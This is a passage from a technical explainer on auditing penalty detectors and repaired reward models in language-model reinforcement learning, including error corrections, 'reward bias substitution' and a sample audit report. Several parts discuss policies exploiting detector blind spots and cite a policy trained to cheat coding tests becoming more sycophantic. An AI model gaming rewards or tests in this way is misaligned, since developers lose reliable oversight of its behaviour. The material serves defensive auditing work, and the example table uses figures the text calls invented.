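The denominator is J, which is 0.70 when R = 0.75 and F = 0.05. An unpenalised response gets 0.75/0.70 = 1.07 and a penalised one gets −0.25/0.70 = −0.36. Clean responses average 1 and responses with the behaviour average 0, exactly as they would with a perfect detector.

This correction works only if errors are random. Suppose the 75% is the average recall over a common form of the behaviour, with 82% recall, and a rare form, with 15%. After correction, the common form averages −0.10 and the rare form averages +0.86. The overall average is right, but the rare form still earns almost as much as a clean response.

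The correction also has no effect in GRPO if the developer applies it before the usual normalisation, because it multiplies every reward by one constant and adds another, and the normalisation removes both. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the correction in place of the normalised advantage. When the detector supplies only part of the reward, the correction amounts to raising the penalty from L to L/J. When J is small, the updates are very noisy and errors in estimating J matter more.

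Their forward correction needs only F. It gives each penalised response a weight of F − 1 and each unpenalised one F. These weights average zero for clean responses and −J for responses with the behaviour, so the expected update points in the right direction. In tests on mathematics problems, they estimated F during training and used this correction with a rule-based checker. Average accuracy was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the checker alone, depending on the model. Some of the gain may come from bypassing the normalisation.

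Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on the answer's format. The false-alarm rate F was 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Average accuracy was 17.6% without correction, below the untrained model's 20.3%, and about 31–32% with either correction. This shows that the corrections can tolerate some systematic false alarms. But the miss rate was 20% for every format, so the experiment did not test a blind spot that a policy could exploit.

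### Why a repair requires a new audit of every behaviour

Each of these repairs targets a known fault. If an audit checks only that fault, a repair can look successful even though it has made something else worse. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Undesirable features of a response tend to occur together, and each carries some information about quality. When a repair stops the reward from responding to one feature, training may push the policy towards another.

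Their main experiment is the one with length penalties described earlier. Each run lasted 600 steps, and they used four random seeds for each penalty size.

| Measure | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
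| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The rate at which the policy gave in to users didn't change significantly. This repair would have passed an audit that checked only length. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the other changes but doesn't fully establish how. Hedges take up words, so a length penalty discourages them directly. Shorter answers also leave less room to work through a problem, which may explain some of the lost accuracy even if the policy didn't shift towards another feature that the reward model favours. The researchers used one policy and one reward model, so it is unclear how often such large side effects occur.

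Beigi and colleagues found a related effect between behaviours that seem to have little in common. When they trained an attacking policy only to cheat on coding tests, its rate of sycophancy also rose, from 36.2% to 58.7%.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an auditor can't always tell a successful repair from a harmful one by scoring a fixed set of responses. They construct four starting policies for which every score on the fixed set is identical, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. Training with the repaired reward improves one policy cleanly, improves another while strengthening a different bias, and makes the other two worse. The proof uses a simplified mathematical setting and shows that this can happen, not that it usually does. An auditor can tell the four outcomes apart by comparing responses from policies optimised on the original and repaired rewards,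 if the comparison includes the feature that changed.

The researchers surveyed 30 published works on repairs, and none reported enough evidence to show that its repair had removed one bias without strengthening another. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better results from the optimised policy but not how its other undesirable features had changed.

One example is the length correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which Lamparth and colleagues tested on five reward models. Across all prompts together, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt, and within a single prompt the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points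 for one reward model. The length repair by Fein and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, did better, improving the selected responses for four of the five reward models but making them worse for the AllenAI model.

A new audit should therefore cover every behaviour on the developer's list, with cases that were not used in the repair. Even then, it can only rule out substitution among the behaviours it measures.

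### What an audit report should contain

A reader should be able to check the decision from the report alone. The report should state the labelling rule, the source of the responses, the definition of a penalty, the counts behind each rate, and the level of J that training requires. It should also identify the exact version of the reward, including its component weights, because changing a weight can reverse the result.

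After a repair, the report needs more. Lamparth and colleagues recommend four additions:

- the change in quality when a policy is optimised on the repaired reward, either through best-of-N selection or a short training run
- the change in other undesirable features of that policy's responses, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy
- the scale of the reward before and after the repair
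- results for at least two starting policies from different model families.

A repair can change the scale of a reward model's scores, which is easy to overlook. For one Skywork reward model, the hedging repair cut the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2. A fixed deduction for flagged responses would then be almost four times as large relative to that gap.

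The example below uses the invented figures from the section on labelled responses, with g = 0.3 and L = 1.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reward | Total reward, version 1, with all component weights listed |
| Policy | Checkpoint before training |
| Target behaviour | Labelling rule, version 2, with two forms, A and B |
| Responses | 200 with the behaviour and 400 clean, all written by the policy, one per prompt |
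| Labelling | Two people, who saw neither the reward nor each other's labels |
| Definition of a penalty | A flag from the monitor, which deducts 1.0 |
| Required level | J above 0.30 |
| False alarms | 20 of 400, F = 0.05 (0.03 to 0.08) |
| All cases | 150 of 200, R = 0.75 (0.69 to 0.80), J = 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) |
| Form A | 147 of 180, R = 0.82 (0.75 to 0.87), J = 0.77 (0.70 to 0.82) |
| Form B | 3 of 20, R = 0.15 (0.05 to 0.36), J = 0.10 (0.00 to 0.31) |
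| Prevalence | 12% of 10,000 responses flagged, so about 10% show the behaviour (7% to 13%) |
| Precision at that prevalence | 63% |
| Decision | Form A passes. Form B is undecided. Do not train yet |
| Next step | Label at least 20 more cases of form B |
| After any repair | Repeat the audit for every behaviour on the list, with new cases |

Form B makes up about 1% of the policy's responses, so finding 20 more cases at random would take about 2,000 labels. If the monitor flagged three of those 20 as well, the interval for J would run from about 0.02 to 0.24, and form B would fail. A penalty set from the lower limit would have to exceed about 18, and at that size false alarms would lower the average reward for clean responses by 0.9. The developer would do better to add a grader for form B or repair the reward.
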